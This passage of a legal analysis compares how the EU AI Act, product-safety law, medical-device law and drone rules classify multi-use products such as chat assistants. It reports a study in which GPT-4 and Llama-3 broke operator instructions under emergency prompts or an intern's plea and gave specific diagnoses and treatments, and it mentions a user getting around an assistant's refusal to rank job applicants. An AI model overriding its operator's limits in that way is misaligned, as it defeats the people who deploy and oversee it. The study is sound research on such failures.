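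Company C's list of exclusions is a partial substitute because it puts ranking applicants outside the intended purpose but doesn't specify how much ranking would change that purpose. Schnurr wants guidance on assistants that gradually come to serve high-risk purposes through the everyday actions of staff, without a deliberate decision by the employer.

He suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether many small updates to a high-risk system add up to a substantial modification. Employers could review their staff's uses of an assistant in a similar way, but they would have to keep and read records of what employees asked.

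### Possible thresholds

Suppose the HR employee in the example session uses Company C's assistant and gets around its refusal to rank people. The summaries and the ranking matter here, but the letter does not, and the chest-pain question raises the separate issue of private users.

It makes sense to start with the kind of output, because it determines whether there is a high-risk use at all. DLA Piper identifies "material influence" on a decision about an individual as the key test in the draft. A ranking easily meets this test, while a list of past jobs usually does not. But the test concerns only the effect on a decision, so a regulator would need a further threshold to determine whether one such use changes the assistant's purpose.

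| Threshold for a change of purpose | She ranks five candidates once, against company policy | She ranks applicants every week, and her managers don't know | Her department ranks applicants every week with management's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single use | Employer becomes provider | Employer becomes provider | Employer becomes provider |
| Repeated use | No change | Employer becomes provider | Employer becomes provider |
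| Use that the employer has approved or knowingly tolerated | No change | No change | Employer becomes provider |
| A written decision by the employer | No change | No change | Depends on whether anyone wrote it down |

A single-use threshold is simple and would give the first five candidates the same legal protection as the next five hundred. But it would also make a large firm liable as a provider because one employee disobeyed it for a few seconds, which seems excessive when the firm has forbidden the practice and trained its staff.

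Requiring repeated use would avoid that result, and a habit is better evidence of a purpose than an isolated act. But the Act doesn't set a number of uses. A recruitment agency could reach a threshold in one morning, while a small firm that hires once a year might never reach it, even though the harm to a rejected candidate does not depend on how often the firm has used an assistant this way.

Approval fits the wording of the Act better, since an intended purpose requires somebody to intend it. Here that would be the employer, which would also take on the provider's duties. But managers would then have a reason not to find out what their staff were doing. A regulator could reduce this problem by including uses that the employer should have known about, though this would lead to more argument over what a reasonable employer would have noticed. A written decision would be easier to prove than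 approval, but employers could too easily avoid making one.

Approval or knowing tolerance is probably the best of these thresholds. It would leave the five candidates in an unauthorised ranking without the Act's high-risk protections, although other laws would still apply to the employer.

### Duties that come before the trigger

A provider must meet its duties before it supplies a system or puts it into service. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own first use for its intended purpose. An employer that starts using an assistant for hiring should therefore complete the conformity assessment before the assistant first ranks candidates.

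A company that builds a recruiting tool can manage this because it decides to make the tool months before anyone uses it. That gives it time to test the tool, write the documentation and carry out the assessment. If it cannot meet the requirements, it can abandon the project before the tool has ranked any applicants.

There is no such interval with the HR employee's request. If one ranking is enough, the employer becomes a provider when she sends the request and has already missed the deadline for its duties. A later assessment would not help the five candidates.

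This is another reason to prefer approval as the threshold. An employer can decide to allow ranking before any ranking happens, so it has time to comply or change its mind. Repeated use gives at least some warning. Knowing tolerance works less well, because managers would usually learn of the practice after it had begun.

Legislators could instead have allowed some duties to be met after the use, as the Act does with authorisation for police facial recognition in an emergency. But a provider cannot assemble a quality-management system in a day, which is all a judge may need to decide on one police operation. Requiring such a system for a single list of five names would also be odd.

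### How much of the assistant becomes high-risk?

Bertuzzi imagines that OpenAI forbids customers to screen CVs with ChatGPT but makes an exception for a few valuable clients. ChatGPT might then be high-risk for everyone, or only for those clients. Bertuzzi suggests that the clients' version and the general version could count as different systems because they have different intended purposes, even if the software is identical.

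The phrase "that specific AI system" in Article 25(2) supports the same reading. If an employer becomes the provider of the Copilot its staff use for hiring, Microsoft presumably remains the provider of Copilot for everyone else. The classification would then apply to one customer's use rather than to the whole product.

Within the firm, however, Article 25 does not treat the ranking and the letter separately. It makes the "AI system concerned" high-risk, so the employee would be using a high-risk system the next time she asked for a translation, and so might her colleagues in marketing. The employer could limit this by giving the HR department a separate version with its own instructions and access controls. Even then, every task in that version would have the same tier, because a single interaction might change a system's tier under Article 25 but cannot have its own.

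### The missing guidelines

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying Article 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission plans one document on responsibilities along the AI value chain and another on substantial modification (European Commission, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). In December 2025 it said that the AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*).

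The European Commission promised, in a footnote to its May 2026 draft on classification, that the Article 25 guidelines would explain in more detail when a third party becomes a provider. As of early December 2026, those guidelines do not seem to have been published. The high-risk duties for recruitment begin in about a year, and employers must decide before then what their HR staff may ask an assistant to do, for now without that guidance.

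## How does product-safety law treat goods with many uses?

EU product-safety law requires the manufacturer of a product with many uses to carry out a single assessment before sale, covering the intended use and any other use the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The AI Act borrowed this model, which works well for kitchen knives and woodworking machines but less well for a chat assistant, mainly because an assistant can cause so many unrelated kinds of harm.

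### One assessment before sale

The EU has separate laws for many kinds of product, including toys, lifts and machinery. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook from 2022, explains the rules these laws share. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* (2023) applies to consumer products where no more specific EU law covers the product or one of its risks.

Under this regulation, companies may sell only safe products. A product is safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, it presents no risk or only the minimum acceptable risk compatible with its use. Before sale, the manufacturer must analyse the product's risks and write technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), each product model needs one set of documents, and a version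 whose different features may affect safety needs its own set. The regulation has no risk tiers. A complicated or risky product needs more paperwork, but every product must meet the same safety requirement.

After a product is sold, the manufacturer must keep its documentation up to date, investigate complaints, report serious accidents and, if necessary, recall the product. These duties help to correct the first assessment when it turns out to be wrong.

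Foreseeable use matters more in product-safety law than in the AI Act, where foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. The general product safety regulation covers anything consumers are likely to use, even if the manufacturer meant it only for professionals. Under the Blue Guide, a use is foreseeable if it could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and manufacturers should imagine how an average user would treat the product. The maker of a professional machine tool is not responsible if a rental firm hires it out to untrained consumers. But under the Blue Guide, makers of professional tools should also allow for amateurs in their designs and instructions, so it is unclear where a manufacturer's responsibility stops.

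The Blue Guide also defines intended use more broadly than the AI Act does. Its definition covers both the use described in the manufacturer's information and the ordinary use that follows from a product's design and construction. A company that sold a bread knife as a letter opener, for example, could not ignore the risks of slicing bread. The AI Act's definition doesn't include ordinary use, though paragraph 12 of the draft classification guidelines partly restores it for broadly advertised assistants. Critics of that paragraph can fairly object that the Act's definition doesn't mention design, but product law ordinarily takes design into account when determining intended use.

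The framework behind the Blue Guide may soon change, because the Commission is reviewing it as part of a planned "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The European Parliament (2026) listed a proposal as expected in the third quarter of 2026.

### A kitchen knife and a workshop machine

The manufacturer of a kitchen knife cannot list everything people will cut with it, and doesn't need to, because the knife can injure someone in only a few ways, whatever the food. It may slip, the blade may snap, or a child may pick it up. The manufacturer can also easily foresee that some people will misuse the knife to prise open tins, so it has to think about how the blade behaves when bent.

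Under the recitals to the European Union's general product safety regulation, the manufacturer should first make the product safe through its design, then use warnings and instructions for whatever risk remains. Some risk has to remain in a knife, because a blade that can cut meat can also cut a finger. The Commission's guidelines give knives as an example of products that need no safety instructions, because consumers already know the danger. A stabbing is not a foreseeable use in the Blue Guide's sense, since it is unlawful, and criminal law deals with the attacker.

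The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023), which will apply from January 2027, defines machinery roughly as parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application". A workshop machine that saws, planes and drills wood has several functions, but its maker chose them all and can assess them together. The maker can fit guards over the saw blade and planing cutter, and can explain in the instructions how to use each function properly and what precautions to take. According to a summary by iTeh Standards, the risk assessment must cover every stage of the product's life, including future software updates and any autonomous operation.

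Unlike the general regulation, the machinery regulation has something like risk tiers. Its Annex I lists categories of machinery that must go through special assessment procedures. To choose these categories, the Commission considers how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, and how often and how long people are exposed. It counts harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse and looks at accident data for at least the previous four years. Misuse can therefore affect a machine's tier, but only through a decision about the whole category.

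If the workshop machine belonged to a listed category, it would stay there even when its owner only wanted to drill a hole. Similarly, a high-risk assistant stays high-risk when Company A's customer uses it to translate a letter. Covering harmless uses causes little trouble with machines, because the manufacturer has already fitted the guards and drilling a hole adds no paperwork. An employer that uses a high-risk assistant has continuing duties, such as oversight and keeping logs, so an overly broad tier is a greater burden there.

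The machinery regulation also covers functions that owners add later. "Interchangeable equipment" is a device that an operator attaches to a machine already in service to change its function or add a new one. The regulation treats these attachments as products in their own right, except for simple tools. A machine therefore usually gains a new function through equipment that a company has designed, assessed and sold, whereas a user can give an AI assistant a new function by typing a sentence that no company has assessed.

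The regulation has a separate class, "partly completed machinery", for equipment that has no specific application yet. This equipment cannot do a particular job by itself, and its maker intends it only for building into something else. A general-purpose AI model is a little like partly completed machinery, but a chat assistant is not, because it is finished and ready to use.

### When a change makes a new product

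The Blue Guide treats a product changed after sale as a new product only if three conditions hold. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Someone must then supply the changed product, or put it into service if the relevant law covers that. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, but need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

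Schnurr traces the AI Act's concept of substantial modification to these criteria. The two product-safety regulations have their own versions of the concept, and the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose is closely related.

| Rule | What has to change | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Performance, purpose or type, in an unforeseen way, with a different hazard or a higher risk | Someone supplies the product or, under some laws, puts it into service |
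| General product safety regulation | The product, in an unforeseen way that affects safety, with a different hazard or a higher risk | Consumers did not make the change, or have it made, for their own use |
| Machinery regulation | The machine, in an unforeseen way, with a new hazard or a higher risk | The change requires certain new guards, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong |
| AI Act, Article 25(1)(c) | The intended purpose | The new purpose makes the system high-risk |

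If a joinery firm adds an automatic feed to its workshop machine, the feed could drag in a worker's hand, a hazard the manufacturer never considered. The addition is a substantial modification if the firm needs a new guard and has to alter the machine's safety controls to make the guard work. But if the firm just starts cutting plastic pipe instead of wood, the machine itself is unaltered. The Blue Guide's criteria are for products that have undergone important changes or an overhaul, and other rules, such as those on safety at work, normally govern a different use of an unaltered product.

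An inspector can see an automatic feed and find out when the firm installed it. The AI Act's purpose-change rule can apply without any such alteration, so an inspector may find no trace of the change in purpose unless someone has kept the prompts.

Under the general product safety regulation, someone who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's duties only for the part affected, unless the change affects the safety of the whole product. Article 25 makes no such distinction, so the whole AI system becomes high-risk. Product law therefore offers a precedent for dividing duties within a product, but by component rather than by occasion of use.

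Under the Blue Guide, the same three criteria apply to software, and an update counts as maintenance if it does not affect compliance. Schnurr thinks the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, could be a useful model for AI. Under that guidance, it matters whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes known risks more likely or more serious. The AI Act also lets the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale describe expected changes in the first conformity assessment, so that those changes do not later count as substantial modifications. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but leaves more room for later changes.

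### The conditions behind a single assessment

One assessment is enough for most goods because they have few uses, their physical form limits those uses, neither the goods nor their uses change quickly, and their hazards are mostly physical. A general assistant does not fully meet any of these conditions.

The number of hazards a product has matters more than the number of uses. A knife has thousands of uses but only a handful of hazards, so its manufacturer can study the hazards and ignore most of the uses. Assistants also have some hazards that are common to many uses. An assistant may invent facts or reveal confidential text whatever the task, and its provider can test for both before release. But a mistranslated letter, an unfair ranking and bad advice about chest pain have little in common. The provider would learn almost nothing from good translation results about how the assistant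 ranks applicants who have taken career breaks. It would need a separate analysis for each serious use, so the single assessment would really be a collection of assessments. The provider might not know which uses to include, since Schnurr thinks it may be impossible for a provider with many business customers to monitor everything they do with its system.

The physical form of most goods limits their uses without any effort from the manufacturer. A bread knife, for example, is poorly suited to drilling holes, so nobody has to forbid it. An AI assistant can work on almost anything a person can put into words, so its limits have to come from training, instructions and filters. Company C used these to stop its assistant from ranking applicants, much as a manufacturer fits a guard to a machine. But a guard blocks the operator's hand regardless of why the operator is reaching in, while a filter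 against ranking may have to distinguish recruiters from candidates.

Goods also change slowly, and a knife bought in 2024 is still the same knife apart from wear. Under the Blue Guide, each individual item must comply with the law when a company first supplies it, which makes sense for items that stay the same. The provider of an online assistant, however, can change it for every customer overnight. Schnurr describes frequent updating as intrinsic to how companies build AI systems, and notes that providers often give randomly selected users a new version to compare it with the old one. Two colleagues could therefore be using different versions at the same time.

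The tests for substantial modification can handle much of this, because a provider at least knows when it releases an update. They are less useful when people find a new use for an unchanged assistant. Recruiters might discover that an assistant ranks applicants quickly, and thousands of firms could adopt the practice before the provider noticed.

The last condition is that hazards are mostly physical. If a guard fails and a saw injures someone, the victim and the employer know at once, and the manufacturer will probably hear about it. The Commission relies on such reports when it revises the machinery categories. A job applicant who never learns that an AI assistant ranked her cannot report a bad ranking. Even if she could, the general product safety regulation protects only the health and safety of consumers, so it would not help her if she lost the job.

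### Chatbots as consumer products

The chest-pain question fits general product law much better than the ranking, because it concerns a consumer's health and any provider can foresee that people will ask such questions. Whether answering it makes the assistant a medical device is a separate matter.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat apps and chatbots as products under the general product safety regulation. They also cover risks to mental health, such as depression, anxiety and poor sleep, and the safety risks of low-risk AI products. On this reading, a chat assistant sold to consumers needs a safety assessment before release even if the AI Act places it outside the high-risk tier. The assessment must consider any learning and predictive functions.

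Lawyers are not sure the Commission is right that the regulation covers software on its own. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes that the regulation's definition of "product" does not mention software. Until the Commission took a broader position in November 2024, the general view was that software mattered only as a component that affected the safety of a physical product. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), considers the inclusion of pure software questionable given how legislators made the regulation. The recitals do mention software updates, but these could be updates to a physical product such as a connected toy. The regulation also excludes services, and the provider of an online assistant might argue that it sells a service.

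If the Commission is right, an assistant outside the high-risk tier is still subject to a general safety duty. But this duty covers only harm to health and safety, and it sets no standard for how well an assistant must answer a question about chest pain. A warning to consult a doctor would help the provider comply, though the recitals give design priority over warnings, so a provider that relied on the warning alone would have a weak case that it had met the duty.

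### Computers and solvents

The best reply to these doubts is that open-ended tools are nothing new. People use computers to write novels, run payrolls and commit fraud. A workshop might use the same solvent to thin paint and clean metal. Computer manufacturers assess the hazards of the device, not everything its owner might do with it. Other laws cover particular uses.

The machinery regulation follows this division. It excludes computers and other information technology equipment covered by the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and those rules don't cover what people calculate or write. It also lets member states make their own rules to protect people who use machinery, provided these don't lead to changes in the machines that are incompatible with the regulation. Chemicals law likewise restricts particular uses of a substance. By analogy, the provider of an AI assistant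 would deal with the hazards common to all tasks, and employment and data-protection law would govern how employers rank job applicants, whether they use an assistant, use a spreadsheet or do it by hand.

Much of this is right. It shows that a product with unlimited uses does not need an unlimited assessment. It also supports regulating uses rather than individual interactions, since a workshop can decide once how to handle a solvent rather than each time a worker wets a cloth.

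The comparison between AI assistants and goods with many uses works only if the user can control the hazard. A supplier can describe a solvent's properties without knowing what each customer will clean, and the customer can then open a window or hand out gloves. An employer cannot correct an assistant's tendency to undervalue some applicants, and is unlikely to discover it from five CVs. Assistants also differ from computers, which cannot rank applicants until someone writes or installs a program for the job. That program can have its own maker, purpose and assessment, whereas a general assistant arrives already able to rank applicants.

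Rules on use would therefore have to apply to the provider as well as the employer. For example, they could allow employers to rank applicants only with an assistant whose provider had tested it for ranking. The provider would then need to assess each regulated use it wanted to offer, but not every conversation.

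## How do medical-device rules handle software that is a device for only some tasks?

Medical-device law can regulate one part of a program without regulating the rest. In the EU, the part of a hospital program that plans radiotherapy doses is a medical device, while the part that sends out invoices is not. US law similarly divides a product into "functions". These units are smaller than the whole systems the AI Act classifies, but in both the EU and the US, whether one counts as a medical device still depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A general assistant that nobody sells for medical use is therefore probably not a medical device, even when it answers a question about chest pain.

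### Brain Products and Snitem

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the EU's main law on medical devices, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. As under the AI Act, the evidence of intended purpose is the manufacturer's own labels, instructions, sales material and statements. The regulation also counts the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, which sets out the medical evidence for the device.

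Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both on an earlier directive, show how much a product's status as a medical device depends on its manufacturer's intentions. *Brain Products* (C-219/11), from 2012, concerned a system for recording the brain's electrical activity, which BioSemi sold without certifying it as a medical device. A competitor, Brain Products, tried to stop the sales, and BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It did not matter that a hospital could have used the same equipment on patients.

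The CJEU's Fourth Chamber decided the second case, *Snitem* (C-329/16), on 7 December 2017. France required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The trade association Snitem and Philips France argued that some of this software was already a medical device with a CE mark, so France could not demand a second approval. A CE mark shows that a product meets EU requirements and may circulate freely.

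The Court held that software is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's data to detect, for example, contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. It is a device "in respect of that function", even though it never touches the patient's body. A program that only stores patient records is not a device, and neither is one that only repeats the contraindications in a drug's instructions. If a program has both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark. Under the French decree, too, a program with several functions needed certification only for those that helped with prescriptions.

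The CJEU also repeated that use in a medical setting is not enough to make software a device, because its purpose must be *specifically* medical. Device law therefore treats chat assistants very differently than paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act does. If Company A mentions neither recruitment nor medicine, its silence about recruitment counts against it under the draft guidelines, while its silence about medicine helps it under device law.

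### Modules in the EU guidance

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states and is chaired by the Commission, has turned these principles into a series of steps. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, last revised in 2025, is not binding, but manufacturers rely on it. Under the guidance, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, for the benefit of individual patients. A medical atlas is not a medical device because it is not about any particular patient.

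The risk of harm does not affect whether software counts as a medical device. It matters only afterwards, when the manufacturer determines the device's class, from I (lowest risk) to III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. If several classification rules apply to a device, the strictest one determines its class.

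An app's purpose can change its risk class even when the calculation is much the same. Under the MDCG guidance, an app that calculates a woman's fertile days to help her conceive is in class I, but software for contraception is in class IIb.

The guidance also covers modules that a manufacturer adds to an existing product, including one that detects dementia in recordings from an ordinary voice recorder. The added module is a medical device with its own class, and the voice recorder stays outside the regulation. The manufacturer has to define where each module begins and ends, and tell users which ones carry the CE mark.

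A manufacturer cannot set the limits of a medical module purely to suit itself. If the module depends on a non-medical function, the manufacturer must include that function in its assessment. For instance, if a diagnostic extension runs inside an unregulated platform, the manufacturer must assess it together with the platform's screens, because a confusing screen could lead a doctor to misread the result. The combination must also be safe as a whole.

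The device rules are more lenient than the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, which classify a tool that both writes job descriptions and recommends candidates as high-risk as a whole. The device rules' approach would regulate only the recommendation function, unless it depended on the job-description function.

### Intended use in the United States

US law defines a medical device in much the same way, as an article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can use a wider range of evidence of intended use. Under 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer this from what they say, how they designed the product and how they distribute it.

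Under the regulation, the FDA will not conclude that the maker of a lawfully marketed device intends a new use *solely* because the maker knows that healthcare providers use the device that way. This limit doesn't cover a general assistant used by a patient, because the assistant is not an authorised device and the patient is not a healthcare provider. The maker's knowledge that people ask the assistant about symptoms could therefore count as evidence that the maker intends a medical use, though probably not as conclusive evidence.

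Another provision, 21 CFR 807.65, exempts manufacturers of "general purpose articles", such as chemical reagents and laboratory equipment, from registering with the FDA. The exemption applies if people trained in using the articles generally know their uses and nobody labels or promotes them for medical use. An AI assistant's provider can easily avoid medical promotion. The condition about known uses is harder to meet because most users have no training, and people keep finding uses the provider did not expect.

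### Software functions outside the device definition

In 2016, Congress removed five categories of software function from the device definition. If a product has both device and non-device functions, the FDA may not regulate the non-device functions as devices, but it may assess how they affect the safety and effectiveness of the device functions. In its 2020 guidance on such products, the agency defined a function as a distinct purpose of the product. A program that stores, transfers and analyses data therefore has three functions, even if they share most of their code.

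One excluded category is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps healthcare professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion, which applies function by function. A function must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
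- It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific directive.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

A language model may not meet the last condition. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 article on clinical misdiagnosis, argues that language models fail it because the reasons a model gives for its answer are also generated text and may not be what produced the answer. That seems too sweeping when the model cites a published guideline that the doctor can check. But the article also points out that a model may cite a real source that does not support its claim, and a busy doctor could easily miss this.

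The FDA's 2022 guidance expressly ruled out support for time-critical decisions under the third condition, but the 2026 text dropped those words. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns against reading this as a change of policy, because several examples still treat such software as a device. Sequenex, a software company, quotes the agency as saying that functions for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fail the fourth condition. Sequenex also notes that software that advises patients does not qualify for the exclusion.

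A second category covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) is similarly lenient toward other low-risk products only for general wellness. An app can teach breathing exercises that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help someone live well with migraine, but it cannot claim to treat an anxiety disorder. A product also falls outside the policy if its interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or recommends specific clinical action.

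That last rule comes close to grading what a product tells its users. When a reading is outside the normal wellness range, the FDA guidance allows a wellness product to tell the user that a professional evaluation could help, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. An assistant that named a possible heart attack and urged the user to call an ambulance would go well beyond what the guidance allows. The policy makes sense for fitness trackers, but applied to a chat assistant it would favour the vaguer and less useful answer.

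The FDA issued both documents on 6 January 2026 and reissued the one on decision support on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Steven Gonzalez and Jennifer Newberger note that the FDA's commissioner presented the documents as promoting innovation in AI, although neither specifically mentions AI.

### Off-label use

Doctors often use a drug or device for a purpose it has not been approved for, which is called off-label use. US device law restricts what the manufacturer may claim, but expressly leaves doctors free to use a lawfully marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Professional law governs that use, so if a doctor is careless, the patient can sue for malpractice and the licensing board can intervene.

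This arrangement works well for unforeseen uses. The manufacturer does not have to foresee every patient's case, and a doctor who treats a patient off-label does not become the manufacturer. By contrast, an employer that uses Company C's assistant to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act.

But it depends on having a trained person between the product and the patient. The HR employee with chest pain is both the user and the patient, and she has no professional duty to judge the answer correctly. If she relies on bad advice from an assistant that isn't a medical device, neither device law nor professional law protects her.

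### Device-like answers from general models

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep general models from behaving like medical devices. They used the May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Developers have since replaced both models, so the rates of device-like output in the study don't show how current assistants behave.

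The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation. It could therefore support a professional's judgement but not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. A longer version of the prompt added 48 examples quoted from the FDA's guidance.

Each model then received three requests in each of five clinical settings. The first was about preventive care and the second about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose. In the third, the user was an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded for help. The team ran every scenario five times and counted the answers that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment.

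| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models followed the instructions when nothing was urgent but often broke them in emergencies. Adding the 48 examples did not change how often the models broke the instructions in emergencies overall, but Llama-3 broke them about twice as often in response to the intern's plea. Even on preventive care, Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal.

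Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although they list Llama-3 as recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement. Some of the advice, such as inserting an intravenous catheter, was suitable only for clinicians, but some, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, was what any bystander should do. A model that strictly obeyed the prompt would have withheld the advice suitable for bystanders.

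The study therefore shows that prompting alone could not reliably keep two older models within a legal category. It does not show that the models were medical devices, because the researchers measured what the models produced regardless of what their makers intended. The researchers also did not test other safeguards, such as a separate filter on the output. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models.

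The researchers suggest that regulators might authorise "generalised" decision support instead of each medical use separately, or approve the company instead of each device. Either approach would avoid classifying individual answers, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of a system with such a broad purpose.

### Consumer health assistants

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses health records people upload to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, write in the centre's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA leaves ChatGPT Health unregulated, and argue that this is a mistake. They think that people will obviously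 use it to diagnose themselves, and that OpenAI's failure to prevent this is a design feature that the FDA can treat as evidence of intent.

The argument that a provider intends every foreseeable use it fails to block is strongest for a product with "health" in its name and access to medical records. It is weaker as a general rule, because a missing safeguard may only show that the provider was careless or that the use was hard to block. Such a rule could also make an ordinary search engine a medical device.

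Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed the same problem at a workshop with companies, clinicians and other experts in February 2026. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, which are not the agency's policy. Participants thought that simple disclaimers were not enough, and that what a product actually does and the risks it poses should ultimately determine whether it is a device. They thought an assistant that told a user "You have this disease" would probably be a device, but one that said "You may have this disease" would not.

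A provider could easily evade that line by training its assistant to add "may" to every diagnosis. The line also seems inconsistent with the report's own explanation of UK rules. If the users are laypeople, even an indicative diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis", which affects the device's risk class.

One case at the workshop was Nu, a health coach that the company Numan offers as a wellness tool. Numan plans to have it explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu might become a device once it began to interpret an individual's medical data, even though the coach and the app would stay the same. They also worried that strict safeguards on regulated products would drive people to general assistants that have none. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. Stopping would protect some users but deprive others of a useful warning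 to see a doctor.

### Classifying the chest-pain question

The employee's question has no device status of its own under either regime. Its treatment depends on the product she types it into.

| Product | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant, never promoted for health | Not a device | Probably not a device, though design and known use could count against the provider |
| Health assistant that interprets personal records but disclaims diagnosis | Probably a device, if the provider promotes that interpretation | Disputed; the FDA has not treated ChatGPT Health as one |
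| Tool sold to tell people whether chest pain needs a doctor | Device, probably class IIb or III | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the requirements |

It is unclear whether the specialised tool belongs in EU class III or class IIb. The regulation's wording suggests class III, because a wrong reassurance could cause death. But under the MDCG guidance, the class also depends on how directly the information determines care, and software that only guides the next step in a critical condition is in class IIb. Both classes require assessment by an outside body, so an AI tool of this kind would also be high-risk under the AI Act's Annex I route.

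In the US, the specialised tool could not qualify for the decision-support exclusion, because it advises patients, or for the wellness exclusion, because it concerns disease. However, in its 2022 policy on device software, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements on programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a doctor. A chatbot that asks about chest pain does something similar, though its conversation is much less predictable than a checklist. Even without enforcement, such a tool would legally be a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

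The employee is using her firm's general assistant, so EU device law almost certainly doesn't cover her question. That would be true even if the assistant gave the same answer as a class III device.

### One model with many functions

Modules are easiest to separate when each has its own code. A hospital's invoicing module, for example, cannot check a dose, however a doctor phrases the request. But a chat assistant uses one model and one text box for everything.

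Software can still be divided into modules when they share code. The EU guidance requires the manufacturer to identify a module's boundaries, and the FDA defines functions by their purpose. A provider could therefore create a health function with its own entry point, instructions, medical sources, filters and tests, even if the same model also translates letters. The health function could be a medical device while the translator remained ordinary software.

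The provider would still have to assess the shared model as part of the health function, because the function cannot work without it. An update meant to improve translation might also change the medical answers, so the provider would need to retest the health function or keep it on an older version of the model. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of such models conflict with the EU's approach to managing device risks, even after a provider has adapted them to a medical task. That conflict makes the assessment harder, but the provider would at least know which task to test.

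The more serious difficulty is that users can ask health questions outside the health function. The employee asked about her chest in the same conversation where she ranked the candidates. To enforce the boundary, the assistant would have to detect such questions and either refuse them or send them to the health function, so the provider would still be sorting individual interactions.

A module is therefore a workable unit for tasks that a provider deliberately offers, because the provider can describe and test them before sale. Modules would also let providers comply only for the high-risk parts of an assistant, as Dantas suggests. A provider could sell applicant ranking as a separate, fully assessed function and leave translation outside the high-risk tier. But a recruiter could still paste five CVs into the ordinary chat window, and the assessment would not cover the ranking she got there.

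## Which laws grade the operation or transaction instead of the product?

EU law grades drone flights, single card payments, businesses' uses of chemicals, and individual pieces of investment advice. The same product or firm can have light duties one day and heavy duties the next, so legislators can attach duties to something smaller than a product. But these regimes depend on facts that somebody can establish before the act, on an operator who answers for it, and on other rules that already cover the product or the firm. A conversation with a general assistant meets all three conditions only weakly.

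### One drone, two flights

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sorts drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. An open flight needs no approval. For a specific flight, the operator normally assesses the risk and obtains an authorisation from the national aviation authority, but some standard kinds of flight need only a declaration. The certified category resembles ordinary aviation, with a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, in some cases, a licensed pilot.

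Suppose a surveying firm owns a drone that weighs six kilograms, measures 90 centimetres across and can fly at up to 20 metres per second. On Monday the firm uses it to photograph an empty field. The flight falls in the open category because the pilot keeps the drone in sight and below 120 metres, and the nearest houses are half a kilometre away.

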